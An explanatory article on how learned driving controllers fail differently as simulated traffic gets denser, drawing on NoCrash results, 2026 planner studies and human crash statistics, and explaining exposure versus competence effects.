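# How the failures of learned driving controllers change as traffic gets denser

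## Learned driving controllers, traffic density and the kinds of failure

A learned driving controller is a program that learned to drive a car from recorded data or from practice, whereas older systems follow rules written by engineers. It turns inputs such as camera images and the car's speed into steering, throttle and braking, or into a short planned path that simpler software then follows. Researchers also call the controller a policy, and they call the car it drives the ego vehicle. They mostly test controllers in simulators because this is safer and lets others repeat the test. A common choice is CARLA, an open-source simulator with several small towns, where the tester picks the route, the weather and the number of other cars.

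The number of other cars affects both how often a learned driving controller fails and how it fails. A controller that leaves its lane on an empty road may, in heavy traffic, hit another car first, or stop behind one and never start again. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) presents NoCrash, a benchmark that tests the effect of traffic by running the same routes through an empty town, regular traffic and dense traffic.

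### Copying an expert, or learning by trial

Behaviour cloning treats driving as a copying exercise. An expert drives, a recorder stores what the expert observed and did at each moment, and training adjusts the controller until its outputs match. Codevilla and colleagues write the objective as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \ell\big(\pi(o_i, c_i; \theta),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the controller and $\theta$ its adjustable parameters. The observation $o_i$ is one camera image plus the car's speed, $c_i$ is a navigation command such as "turn left", $a_i$ is what the expert did, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch. The expert in this case was a program with access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian. The sum has no term for collisions, so a small steering mismatch adds the same penalty on an open straight as it does beside a parked lorry.

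Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The controller acts, receives a number (the reward) after each step, and training makes the actions that led to more reward likelier. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, give the usual objective, the expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

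The reward at step $t$ is $r_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little under 1, makes later rewards count for less. The controller's behavior depends heavily on what the designer chooses to reward. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the reward is the car's speed as a fraction of its maximum, minus 1 for a collision. Without the speed term, a parked car would score as well as any other.

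Learned driving controllers are trained in simulation, sometimes over billions of interactions. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, train at this scale by self-play. A single policy drives all the vehicles in a scene, so the controller mostly encounters copies of itself.

### Closed-loop testing

Open-loop testing, the easier way to test a controller, shows it recorded scenes and measures how far its outputs lie from what the human driver did. The next scene always comes from the recording, whatever the controller chooses. In closed-loop testing, the controller's action moves the car, and the next observation comes from the car's new position. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists what open-loop testing does not measure: accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, and the ability to recover.

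Suppose a cloned controller steers slightly too far left. The next camera image shows the lane from an off-centre position that a good expert seldom occupied, so the training data contain few examples of what to do there. The controller's next output is then slightly less reliable, and the car may drift further, into views that are absent from the data. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) concludes that a low error on held-out recordings is necessary but not sufficient for good driving.

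The mathematics allows the damage to grow with the square of the length of the drive. *DriveMLP* (2026) restates a bound from earlier work on imitation:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\theta) \le 2T^2\epsilon$$

The left side is the gap in performance between the expert and its copy, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\epsilon$ is the copy's average error per step on states that the expert visited. The bound grows with the square of $T$ because the copy can make a mistake at any of $T$ steps, and one mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps after it. Doubling the length of the drive therefore quadruples the bound, but a controller that recovers well from small mistakes can stay far below it.

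*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) proposes a "snowball effect", in which deviations too small to matter in a four-second open-loop test grow into failures over routes of several minutes. The same study still found a correlation of 0.90 between an open-loop score that includes safety terms and a closed-loop driving score, so open-loop tests can be useful for ranking controllers. Distance from the human's path alone is a worse predictor of closed-loop driving. *Lao Siji* (2026) compared ways of training a controller further. Longer offline imitation gave the lowest open-loop error of its family but also added the most failures that count as the ego vehicle's fault under the scoring rules.

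*LaWanle* (2026) uses the two standard remedies, DAgger and recovery data. In DAgger, the learner drives, an expert supplies the right action for the states the learner reached, and training continues on the enlarged data. Recovery data are demonstrations that start from a disturbed position and return to the lane. Codevilla and colleagues similarly pushed their expert's steering off course for half a second to two seconds at a time and trained only on the corrections. Reinforcement learning has less of this problem because the controller practises on states it reaches by itself. But those states come from the training traffic, and a different density can produce others.

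### Five ways to say how full a road is

Traffic density is the number of vehicles per length of road, usually per kilometre. Few simulator studies state it. Most instead report whichever setting their software offers, and these settings measure different things. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), which trains controllers with rewards from a model that reads images and text, density is the number of cars placed on a map. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* uses the probability that a new vehicle arrives each second. Yan and colleagues fix both the number of vehicles and the headway, the distance in metres from one car to the next. Koprulu and colleagues use the number of controlled agents in a scene.

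Some of these measures can be converted. Codevilla and colleagues report 2.9 km of drivable road in CARLA's Town 1 and 1.4 km in Town 2. The highway study's cars are 5 m long and its shortest headway is also 5 m, so headway there must mean the clear gap between bumpers. The last column below is calculated from these figures.

| Study | What it sets | Values | Cars per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues, training data | Cars on the map, Town 1 | 30 to 70 | 10 to 24 of road |
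| *DriveVLM-RL* | Cars on the map, Town 2 | 0, 20, 40 | 0, 14, 29 of road |
| Yan and colleagues, lightest level | Count and headway | 8 cars, 20–30 m | 29 to 40 per lane |
| Yan and colleagues, heaviest level | Count and headway | 44 cars, 5–10 m | 67 to 100 per lane |
| *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* | Arrival probability per second | 0.5 by default | Depends on speed |
| Koprulu and colleagues | Controlled agents per scene | Varies by scene | Needs the road length |

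The "dense" condition in one study is no denser than the lightest level in another, so words like "regular" and "dense" are safe for comparing conditions within a study but close to meaningless between studies. Even this density comparison is rough, because the car count leaves out the 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles in the Town 2 training traffic, and an average over a whole map is a poor guide to traffic at the junction where the ego vehicle is waiting.

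### Flow, and why full roads are slow

An arrival probability measures flow, the number of vehicles that pass a point in a given time. Flow and density are related by

$$\text{flow} = \text{density} \times \text{speed}$$

Suppose vehicles arrive with a probability of 0.1 per second, or about 360 an hour. If they travel at 15 m/s, the density is roughly 7 vehicles per kilometre. If something ahead slows them to 3 m/s and they keep arriving at the same rate, the density rises to 33 vehicles per kilometre.

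Speeds fall as roads fill because a fast car needs more room. In the safe-distance rules of Yan and colleagues, a car that must be able to stop behind an obstacle needs a gap of

$$d = v\,\delta t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\delta t$ the reaction time and $a$ its hardest braking. (When the vehicle ahead is moving, its own stopping distance reduces the gap required.) Take a one-second reaction, the study's maximum braking of 6 m/s² and its 5 m cars. A gap of 25 m then permits about 12 m/s, a gap of 10 m permits 6.5 m/s, and a gap of 5 m permits less than 4 m/s. Over that range density triples, from 33 to 100 cars per kilometre of lane, while flow stays between about 1,370 and 1,560 cars an hour. So a flow figure alone can hardly tell free-moving traffic from a crawl.

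Some learned controllers slow down more than others as traffic gets denser. In *DriveVLM-RL*, the study's own controller averaged 16.4 km/h in an empty town and 10.7 km/h among 40 cars. A competing controller, trained on a reward for smooth driving, slowed from 15.7 to 14.7 km/h.

### Density is not difficulty

In a long queue moving at walking pace, density is near its maximum, yet every car keeps its lane and the controller's task is to hold a short gap and move off when the leader does. On an almost empty highway, density is close to zero, but if the only other driver swerves into the ego vehicle's lane a few metres ahead, the controller has perhaps a second to brake.

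Yan and colleagues measured something close to the second case. They let cars in the neighbouring lane force a lane change when the ego vehicle came near, at most once per drive. The probability was one in nine for a car with the aggressive driving style and one in 27 for a cautious one. In multi-lane traffic, their controller had no collisions when its neighbours drove normally, but collided in 13.4% of drives when they might cut in.

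Koprulu and colleagues point out that more agents in a scene means more coupled interactions, where one car's new path creates a conflict for another. But the link between density and interaction is loose, so a study that varies only the number of cars tests one kind of driver at several densities, and its result may not hold for more aggressive or more patient drivers.

### The failure modes

A failure mode is a kind of failure defined by what happened rather than why. Most failures that benchmarks record fall into six modes: collision with another vehicle, collision with a pedestrian, collision with a static object, leaving the road, breaking a traffic rule, and stalling.

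Leaving the road is defined by a threshold. In *DriveVLM-RL*, the drive ends when the car is more than 3 m from the centre of its lane. NoCrash has no category for leaving the road, so a car that does so is counted as a collision with "other" if it hits something, or as a timeout if it does not. Rule-breaking includes running a red light or a stop sign, and CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* adds failure to yield to an emergency vehicle.

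A stall is a failure in which the car stops or creeps and does not finish its route in time. Stalls are easy to miss because the car hits nothing. At the highest of the three traffic densities tested in *CARGO* (2026), a study of cooperative merging, the best method merged successfully in 31% of runs, and many runs ended with neither a merge nor a crash. Definitions of a stall also vary. NoCrash applies a time limit to the whole route, while *DriveVLM-RL* counts a car as stuck after more than 90 seconds below 1 km/h. The second rule does not distinguish a car waiting in a long queue from one that fails to start moving when it could.

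Benchmarks often fold the modes into one score, and the mix then disappears. CARLA multiplies route completion by a penalty of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ counts infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is a weight: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.6 for a static object, 0.4 for a red light, 0.25 for a stop sign. A drive that hits a pedestrian scores 0.5. So does one that clips a lamp post and runs a red light.

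Whether the drive continues after a failure also matters. In an earlier CARLA benchmark it did, and Codevilla and colleagues objected that this made it unclear whether a crash after leaving the road was one infraction or two. NoCrash ends the drive at the first serious collision, which gives each failed drive a single cause but doesn't show what would have gone wrong later. Koprulu and colleagues use a simulator that lets cars continue after colliding or leaving the road. A car can therefore reach its goal unsafely, so they had to define a stricter kind of success that excludes such drives.

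### Sorting collisions by angle

"Collision with a vehicle" covers several types of crash, and heavy traffic may change which type occurs. One way to classify them is by the angle between the two cars' headings at impact. Chen, Kung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction*, using five categories from US crash statistics to build a dataset called COLLIDE. They took real driving logs without collisions and gave another car a new path that met the ego vehicle at a chosen angle and time, which produced 8,586 cases.

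| Collision type | Relative heading at impact | Typical event |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | about 0° | One car runs into the back of another |
| Lane change | about 20° | One car cuts into the other's lane |
| Junction crossing | about 90° | Paths at right angles from the start |
| Left turn across path | about 90° | Cars approach head-on and one turns left |
| Opposite direction | about 180° | Head-on |

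Each angle has a tolerance of 10°. The two types at 90° look the same at impact, so Chen and colleagues separate them by the vehicles' headings as they enter the junction, which are at right angles in a crossing and opposite in a left turn.

The division reveals differences that a single collision rate hides. When the team tested PDM, a rule-based planner from a 2023 competition, on newly generated scenarios of each type, it collided in 39% on average, but in 76% of the rear-end cases and 18% of the junction crossings. These figures measure how the planner copes with each type once it arises, but not how common each type is on the road, because the designers balanced the dataset across types.

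The scheme has gaps when used to sort a learned controller's crashes. It covers only vehicles. An impact at 45° fits no category, and the rear-end and lane-change ranges meet at 10°. The heading also doesn't show which car ran into the other. The angle is about 0° whether the ego vehicle hits the car in front or is hit by the car behind, so an analyst also needs the point of contact and a benchmark's fault rules before blaming the controller.

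## Crash causes of imitation-trained drivers in empty, regular and dense traffic

The NoCrash experiments were an early attempt to count failures by cause at more than one traffic density. Codevilla and colleagues used 25 routes with the same start and end points in empty, regular and dense traffic, so differences in the results come from the traffic rather than harder roads.

The study's own controllers learned to drive in Town 1, in four kinds of weather. They were tested there and in Town 2, which was new to them, with two new kinds of weather added. One pass through the routes is 100 drives in training conditions and 50 in the new town with new weather. The published figures average three passes because runs in this version of the simulator are not exactly repeatable.

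In NoCrash, a drive succeeds if the car reaches its goal within a time limit and without a collision above a fixed intensity. CARLA's documentation gives collision intensity in kg·m/s, the unit of momentum, so a light touch at walking pace may not end a drive. An older CARLA benchmark counted any arrival as a success, even if the car had hit something on the way. The best controller in the study succeeded in 92% of drives on that benchmark's task with traffic, and in 90% in a new town and new weather. In NoCrash's regular traffic, it succeeded in 83% of drives, and in 56% in a new town and new weather.

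### Success at three densities

That controller is called CILRS. It extends CIL (conditional imitation learning), an earlier behaviour-cloning controller, with a larger image network and an extra output that predicts the car's own speed. The version in most of the experiments learned from 10 hours of demonstrations. These are the success rates that Codevilla and colleagues report, in per cent of drives:

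| Controller | Conditions | Empty | Regular | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | Training town and weather | 97 | 83 | 42 |
| CILRS | New town and weather | 90 | 56 | 24 |
| CIL | Training town and weather | 79 | 60 | 21 |
| CIL | New town and weather | 24 | 13 | 2 |

Dense traffic hurt CILRS much more than unfamiliar roads did. It lost 55 percentage points when traffic became dense in its training town, but 7 when it moved to the new town and weather without traffic. CIL lost 55 points from the move alone. It could hardly drive in the new town, which affects how its crashes there should be interpreted.

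"Training conditions" refers only to the town and the weather. The training drives had 50 to 100 pedestrians in Town 1, while the original dense setting had 250, according to *Action-Based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020). The empty setting was also outside the training range, since every training drive had at least 30 other vehicles.

The gap is wider in Town 2. *Scaling Vision-based End-to-End Driving with Multi-View Attention Learning* (2023) lists 15 vehicles and 50 pedestrians for regular traffic, and 70 vehicles and 150 pedestrians for dense traffic. The pedestrian counts match the original ones for Town 2, which has 1.4 km of road. Regular traffic there is about 11 vehicles per kilometre and dense traffic is 50, whereas the training data never exceeded 24. The fall in success from regular to dense traffic therefore reflects both the larger number of road users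 and a traffic density beyond any in the training data.

Later studies also changed the traffic settings. *Action-Based Representation Learning* moved the benchmark to a newer version of CARLA, in which pedestrians cross differently, and raised the dense setting to 400 pedestrians in Town 1 and 300 in Town 2 to compensate. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) added a "busy" level between regular and dense because traffic in the dense setting often jammed. A dense-traffic score from 2019 is therefore not directly comparable with one from 2021.

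### What the controllers hit

The table shows the percentage of all drives that ended in each kind of collision, based on an appendix by Codevilla and colleagues. The remaining drives succeeded or ran out of time. "Static object" is the study's "other" category, which covers anything that is neither a vehicle nor a pedestrian.

| Controller and conditions | Traffic | Static object | Pedestrian | Vehicle |
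|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIL, training | Empty | 11.0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Regular | 7.0 | 9.5 | 16.0 |
| | Dense | 4.5 | 20.5 | 49.5 |
| CIL, new town and weather | Empty | 66.7 | 0 | 0 |
| | Regular | 44.0 | 1.3 | 36.7 |
| | Dense | 31.3 | 4.7 | 57.3 |
| CILRS, training | Empty | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| | Regular | 4.7 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| | Dense | 13.3 | 24.3 | 18.3 |
| CILRS, new town and weather | Empty | 5.3 | 0 | 0 |
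| | Regular | 8.0 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| | Dense | 7.3 | 14.0 | 37.3 |

The study also tested two controllers called CAL and MT, but this section omits them because their column labels in the appendix appear to be swapped, judging by the success rates in the main text. The CIL column for the new town under familiar weather may also be mislabeled, since its success rates match MT's elsewhere in the paper. In that column, as traffic gets denser, static collisions fall from 51% to 33% to 25% of drives and vehicle collisions rise from 0 to 35% to 56%, the same pattern as in the table. The rows above do not have this conflict.

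Static collisions are more informative than collisions with vehicles and pedestrians, because lamp posts and walls are present at every traffic density, whereas an empty town has no vehicles or pedestrians to hit. In the training conditions, as traffic got denser, static collisions fell from 11% to 4.5% of drives for CIL but rose from 1.3% to 13.3% for CILRS. The CILRS figures correspond to about 4 and 40 of 300 drives, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

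CIL's wall crashes could decline in traffic even if its steering were no better. NoCrash records only one ending per drive, so a drive that ends in a collision with a vehicle cannot also end against a wall. When half of all drives end against another vehicle, fewer are left that could hit a wall. A hazard calculation can correct for this by counting only the drives still under way.

The same argument cannot explain the CILRS results. Early crashes with cars and pedestrians should have reduced its collisions with static objects too, but those collisions rose. Something about dense traffic made CILRS more likely to leave its path. The study doesn't explain why, but one possibility is that steering and braking rely on the same image features, and a street full of cars and people looked unlike anything in the training data. Another is that the car left its usual line when it reacted to a vehicle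 or pedestrian. The results in the appendix aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The rise in static collisions is also specific to Town 1. It appears there in the new weather too (0 to 11.3%), and in a version of CILRS trained on 100 hours of driving (1.3% to 12.3%). In Town 2 under familiar weather, the 10-hour version's static collisions were at 21.3% in the empty setting and 17.3% in the dense one. A plausible explanation is that CILRS had learned the roads of Town 1 so well that little except traffic disturbed its steering, while in Town 2 it made steering errors with or without traffic.

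### The count and the share can move in opposite directions

The table gives failures as a share of all drives, while the failure mix gives each cause as a share of failures. In training conditions, CILRS failed in about 8 of 300 empty-town drives, and half of those failures were static collisions. In dense traffic it failed in 172 drives, and 23% of those failures were static collisions. The number of static collisions therefore grew about tenfold, from about 4 to about 40, even though their share of failures roughly halved. The car left its path and hit something far more often in dense traffic, so the smaller share does not mean that lane keeping matters less there.

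The most common type of crash also depended on the controller and the town. In dense traffic in the training conditions, CIL mostly hit vehicles, while CILRS hit pedestrians more often than vehicles. In the new town and weather, CILRS hit vehicles more than twice as often as pedestrians. A lower density of pedestrians cannot be the reason for this switch, since dense traffic had about 107 pedestrians per kilometre of road in the new town (Town 2) and 86 in Town 1.

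The demonstrations may explain part of the pedestrian problem. The expert cruised at 35 km/h and started to slow for a pedestrian only within 15 metres, which the car covers in about 1.5 seconds. A learned driver that reacts half a second late has already travelled a third of that distance. Codevilla and colleagues also observed that CILRS reacted better to car models and colours that were common in its training data. Denser traffic therefore means more encounters with the kinds of car it handles badly.

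Training on 100 hours of the same kind of demonstrations instead of 10 did not improve success in dense traffic. The success rate stayed at about 42% in the training conditions and fell from 25% to 13% in the new town and weather, partly because the car more often stopped and did not move again. CIL and CILRS differ in training data as well as in design. CIL's older demonstrations did not include stopping at red lights, so the different crash patterns cannot be attributed to the network alone. Retraining CILRS with another random seed could also change which failure is most common.

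### When more traffic helps

Running a red light does not end a drive in NoCrash, which is partly why the empty town looks easy. In empty traffic, CILRS crossed lights on red 47% of the time in training conditions and 64% of the time in the new town and weather.

*SAM* (2019) introduced Traffic-school, a stricter test that counts red-light violations and leaving the lane as failures, along with crashes. On this test, CILRS succeeded in 2% of drives in the empty new town, 7% in regular traffic and 4% in dense traffic. The study's explanation for the lower success rate without traffic is that the simulator's own cars obey red lights. A controller that is better at stopping for cars than for lights will stop at a red light if a car is waiting in front of it.

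Differences of a few points at such low success rates may be partly noise. But the mechanism is credible, so denser traffic can hide weaknesses as well as expose them. A controller tested only in traffic might seem to have learned to obey traffic lights when it has only learned to follow the car ahead.

### Planners of 2026

Current controllers usually output a short planned path and are called planners. Several studies from 2026 sort their failures in more detail than NoCrash did. None of them varies traffic density as NoCrash did, so they cannot update its main result, but they show how far the mix of failures can shift when the controller changes and the traffic setting stays fixed.

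Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, found that overall scores hid the differences between their planners, and split the failures into two rates:

$$\text{static rate} = \frac{W + L}{R}, \qquad \text{dynamic rate} = \frac{C + V}{R}$$

Here $R$ is the number of routes, $W$ counts collisions with fixed parts of the town, and $L$ counts the times the car drove outside its lane. $C$ counts collisions with other road users, and $V$ counts the red lights and stop signs the car ran.

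The static rate mostly reflects bad steering, and the dynamic rate mostly reflects badly timed acceleration and braking. The tests ran on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, each with one planned situation such as a merge or a pedestrian crossing.

Some planners computed a single best plan, while others used diffusion, which refines random noise into one of several possible plans. The planners also differed in what they predicted, with some giving the car's position at fixed moments and others giving its path and speed separately.

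| Planner | Output | Static rate | Dynamic rate | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan | Timed positions | 0.185 | 0.505 | 51.7 |
| Single plan | Path and speed | 0.055 | 0.447 | 57.4 |
| Diffusion | Timed positions | 0.147 | 0.391 | 56.2 |
| Diffusion | Path and speed | 0.094 | 0.423 | 59.4 |

The two middle rows have nearly the same success rate, but the diffusion planner made almost three times as many static errors and fewer dynamic ones. Training details matter as much as the choice of planner. When Holtz and colleagues trained the single-plan, path-and-speed version without shifted and rotated views of the road, its static error rate rose from 0.055 to 0.314.

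The static and dynamic rates don't correspond exactly to failures on empty roads and failures in traffic, because a car can run a red light on an empty road. In the final system, BevAD, 19% of the failed drives included a red-light violation. Holtz and colleagues also describe late reactions and collisions while merging into a stream of cars, which do depend on traffic, but they give no separate rate for them.

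No single failure dominates everywhere. *TrajWAM* (2026) reports 54 failures on the same 220 routes, including 21 departures from the planned route, 13 vehicle collisions and 12 timeouts (a drive can appear in more than one category). *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) tested a planner called TF++ on CARLA's official leaderboard routes, where collisions were by far the most frequent infraction. TF++ hit other vehicles 1.21 times per kilometre in one town and 1.63 times in another. The two papers used different planners, routes and counting methods, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of traffic.

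### Road edges and late stops

In tests on scenes rebuilt from real recordings, the main problem is driving over the road edge, unlike in dense NoCrash traffic. Shu, Hong and Guo (2026), in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, diagnosed the failures of a camera-only planner in the AlpaSim simulator. A scene scores zero if the car leaves the road, causes a collision or strays too far from the human driver's path. With a few simple safeguards, 29 of 1,198 scenes scored zero, and in 23 of those 29 the planned path itself led over the road edge.

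The car left the road only slightly, often by decimetres. The planner builds its own map of the surroundings, which usually didn't include the edge the car then crossed. A safeguard that steered plans away from mapped road edges took effect in only 27 of 113 such road exits.

Once there were fewer road-edge errors, the other main pattern was front collisions in which the car drove past the point where the human driver had stopped behind a vehicle. These made up half of the remaining at-fault collisions. Poor vision seems a less likely cause here, because the planner rarely missed a vehicle close ahead (8 of 261 cases), at least at standstill. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) also found that planners detect the threat in the large majority of their collisions but fail to respond to it. If that holds generally, better cameras and maps would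 do more to keep cars on the road than to stop them hitting other vehicles.

Fixing the road-edge problem could increase collisions. An early version of the remedy by Shu and colleagues moved the planned path away from the edge without accounting for neighbouring vehicles, and at-fault collisions rose from 5 to 9 on the 1,198 scenes. The final system, GuardLTF, switches the correction off when another vehicle is close and also learned to keep its distance from other road users. On 3,625 validation scenes, it cut total road exits and at-fault collisions from 103 to 45, of which 38 were road exits. But each scene lasts only five seconds and starts from a human driver's position, which leaves little time for conflicts with other traffic to develop.

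*Lao Siji*, an adaptation of the driver-assistance program openpilot, shows that one type of failure can make up a larger share of the total without becoming more common. After training on human recordings alone, the planner scored zero in 91 of 433 AlpaSim scenes: 56 for steering failures (leaving the road or the route), 15 for at-fault front collisions and 20 for other reasons. Practice on situations the planner had reached by itself cut the steering failures to 16 on average. Front collisions stayed at 15, so their share of the zero scores rose from 16% to 42%.

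The extra practice corrected only the steering. Braking relied on a separate rule that limited the car's speed based on the estimated position and speed of the vehicle ahead. Without that rule, front collisions rose to 76 in the same scenes with the same recorded traffic.

Over three training runs, the final planner had 44 at-fault front collisions. In left turns, 9 of 10 collisions were with crossing or oncoming traffic. When stopping or starting from a stop line, 8 of 12 were with crossing traffic, and in right turns, 7 of 12 were with standing vehicles. The human driver's timing is known for 35 of the 44 collisions, and in 31 of those the planner was ahead of the human, typically by about two seconds. The other cars replayed recorded movements and could not brake for a car that arrived early.

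## Telling a change in the controller from a change in exposure

In this invented example, a driver's skill never changes. Speed on the motorway falls linearly with traffic density, from 100 km/h on an empty road to zero at 150 vehicles per kilometre. For each kilometre driven, the risk of running off the road grows with the square of the speed, and the risk of hitting the car ahead grows in proportion to density. The two kinds of crash are equally common at 15 vehicles per kilometre. The table shows the results, with each crash rate set to 1 at the lowest density.

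| Vehicles per km | Speed (km/h) | Run-offs per km driven | Rear-end crashes per km driven | Run-offs as share of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 45 | 70 | 0.60 | 3 | 17% |
| 75 | 50 | 0.31 | 5 | 6% |

Run-offs drop from half of all crashes to about 6%, although the driver handles every situation as before. This is an exposure effect, a change in the failure mix that comes from meeting different situations with the same skill in each. A competence effect comes from handling the same kind of situation better or worse. Results from real controllers usually contain both effects, and readers cannot separate them using the failure mix alone.

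### Rate, share and hazard

A rate is the number of failures divided by an amount of driving, such as kilometres, hours or drives. A share is the number of failures of one kind divided by the total number of failures. A hazard is the rate at which a given failure occurs among drives still under way.

A crash type's share of all crashes can rise even as its hazard falls. Suppose an update cuts the imaginary driver's run-off hazard at 75 vehicles per kilometre by 40% and its rear-end hazard by 80%. Run-offs then make up 16% of crashes instead of 6%. Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding competing risks*, describe the same effect in medical trials: a treatment that lowers the hazards of two events can still make one of them more common if it lowers the other by more.

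The size of the change also depends on whether failures are counted per kilometre or per hour. As traffic rises from 15 to 75 vehicles per kilometre, the driver's run-offs fall by 69% per kilometre driven but by 83% per hour, because the car covers less distance in an hour. *VLADriveBench* (2026), which checks whether a driving model's written reasoning agrees with its actions, shows that averaging over time gives too much weight to standing still. Ten seconds at a red light count five times as much as two seconds of cruising. The benchmark therefore averages over one-metre stretches of road. That would suit steering errors, but a stall would barely affect the average, because a car that never restarts adds no distance.

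### Human crashes in light and heavy traffic

Crash records for human drivers show that different types of crash respond differently to traffic. The Transportation Research Board's *Further Development of the Safety and Congestion Relationship for Urban Freeways* (2014) matched 42,740 crashes on US urban freeways to the traffic density in the 15-minute period when each happened. On its combined curve for three metropolitan areas, the crash rate is 0.72 per million vehicle-miles below 20 cars per mile of lane (12 per kilometre) and 5.77 above 76 (47 per kilometre).

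Crash rates in the underlying data were lowest at middling densities. They were slightly higher on emptier roads, mainly because of single-vehicle crashes, and much higher on fuller roads, where most crashes were between vehicles. The rise at high density was not clear on freeways around Kansas City, probably because they were seldom that full. Crashes also cause congestion, which could produce a similar pattern, but this seems to explain little of the rise. In Sacramento, the researchers traced only 59 of 5.6 million 15-minute periods of unusual congestion to crashes outside work zones, and none of the 59 reached the highest densities.

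In *Relationship between crash rate and hourly traffic flow on interurban motorways*, Martin (2002) found a similar curve on 2,000 km of French motorways. Crash rates were highest below 400 vehicles an hour, lowest at 1,000 to 1,500, and higher again in heavier traffic. Martin found no significant difference between the numbers of crashes by day and by night at any level of traffic, which suggests that darkness does not explain the high crash rates in light traffic.

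*Traffic volume and crashes and how crash and road characteristics affect their relationship* (Høye and Hesjevoll, 2020) gives the clearest split by crash type. It pools 521 statistical models from 118 studies. The models take the number of crashes to be proportional to traffic volume raised to a power $b$. The pooled value of $b$ was 1.210 for multi-vehicle crashes and 0.552 for single-vehicle crashes. When traffic doubles, a vehicle's risk is multiplied by $2^{b-1}$, so its risk of a multi-vehicle crash rises by about 16% and its risk of a single-vehicle crash falls by about 27%. If the two types were equally common at first, single-vehicle crashes would make up 39% of the total after traffic doubled and 18% after it grew tenfold.

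Some roads do not fit this pattern. On rural two-lane highways, *Differences in causality factors for single and multi-vehicle crashes on two-lane roads* (Ivan, Pasupathy and Ossenbruggen, 1999) found that single-vehicle crash rates fell as traffic intensified, but the level of congestion did not explain multi-vehicle crashes. A review, *Effect of traffic volume on road safety* (2016), warns that most of the evidence comes from motorways. Motorways have little in common with the small simulated towns of NoCrash. The skill of human drivers also varies with traffic, because the people on the road at three in the morning, some of them tired or drunk, are a different group from those in the rush hour. So human crash records support the idea that different types of crash respond differently to traffic, but they do not show how much of the shift comes from exposure.

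### Comparisons without a good denominator

Automated cars on public roads raise the same problem, because few operators publish how far their cars drive. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the crash types of automated cars in the US with those in a national sample of police-reported human crashes. The comparison can include every operator that reports crashes to the US road-safety regulator, but as the paper states, it can't show whether automated cars crash more or less often.

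For rear-end crashes, the study also uses a method called quasi-induced exposure to estimate how prone automated cars are to striking the car ahead. The car in front is often there by chance, so the number of times a fleet's cars are struck roughly measures how much they drive in close traffic and can stand in for the missing mileage. If a fleet's cars strike 10 others and are struck 40 times, while human-driven cars strike about as often as they are struck, the fleet seems less prone to running into the car ahead. But a car that brakes abruptly is also struck more often, which would make the fleet seem less prone to striking others than it is.

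Knowing the mileage helps, but it is not enough to tell whether the controller or its exposure changed. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) discusses an analysis of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver. A fair comparison using those miles also depends on where they were driven, on which types of road and under what conditions, because a car has different opportunities to fail in a queue than on an open road.

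### Splitting a change into exposure and competence

If a log records the situation as well as the outcome, an analyst can divide a change in the failure rate into the two effects. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the split for any learned model that moves from one setting to another. For driving, let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the fractions of driving spent in situation $x$ in sparse and dense traffic, and $r_s(x)$ and $r_d(x)$ the controller's failure rates in that situation. Then

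$$R_d - R_s = \underbrace{\sum_x \big(q(x)-p(x)\big)\,r_s(x)}_{\text{exposure}} + \underbrace{\sum_x q(x)\,\big(r_d(x)-r_s(x)\big)}_{\text{competence}}$$

The exposure term changes the situations and holds the failure rates fixed, while the competence term does the reverse. Economists have used a similar tool, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, since the 1970s (*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, 2024). They often use it to estimate how much of a pay gap between two groups comes from differences in schooling and experience, and how much comes from different pay for the same schooling and experience.

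A small invented example shows how the arithmetic works and where it can mislead.

| Situation | Share of km, sparse | Share of km, dense | Failures per 1,000 km, sparse | Failures per 1,000 km, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 80% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Following a car | 20% | 80% | 4 | 6 |

The overall rate rises from 1.6 to 5.0 failures per 1,000 km, an increase of 3.4. Under the formula, exposure accounts for 1.8 of this and competence for 1.6. It is equally valid to weight the competence term by the sparse-traffic shares. Following makes up only 20% of driving in sparse traffic, so the competence effect then shrinks to 0.4 and exposure accounts for 3.0. Competence therefore explains 47% of the increase under the first weighting but only 12% under the second.

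*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares the two failure rates on a shared set of situations, to avoid favouring either setting. If open road and following are weighted equally, the competence effect in the example is 1.0. The comparison can only cover situations that occur in both settings. An empty town has no cars to follow, so a controller's vehicle collisions in dense traffic can't show that it follows cars worse there than in the empty town.

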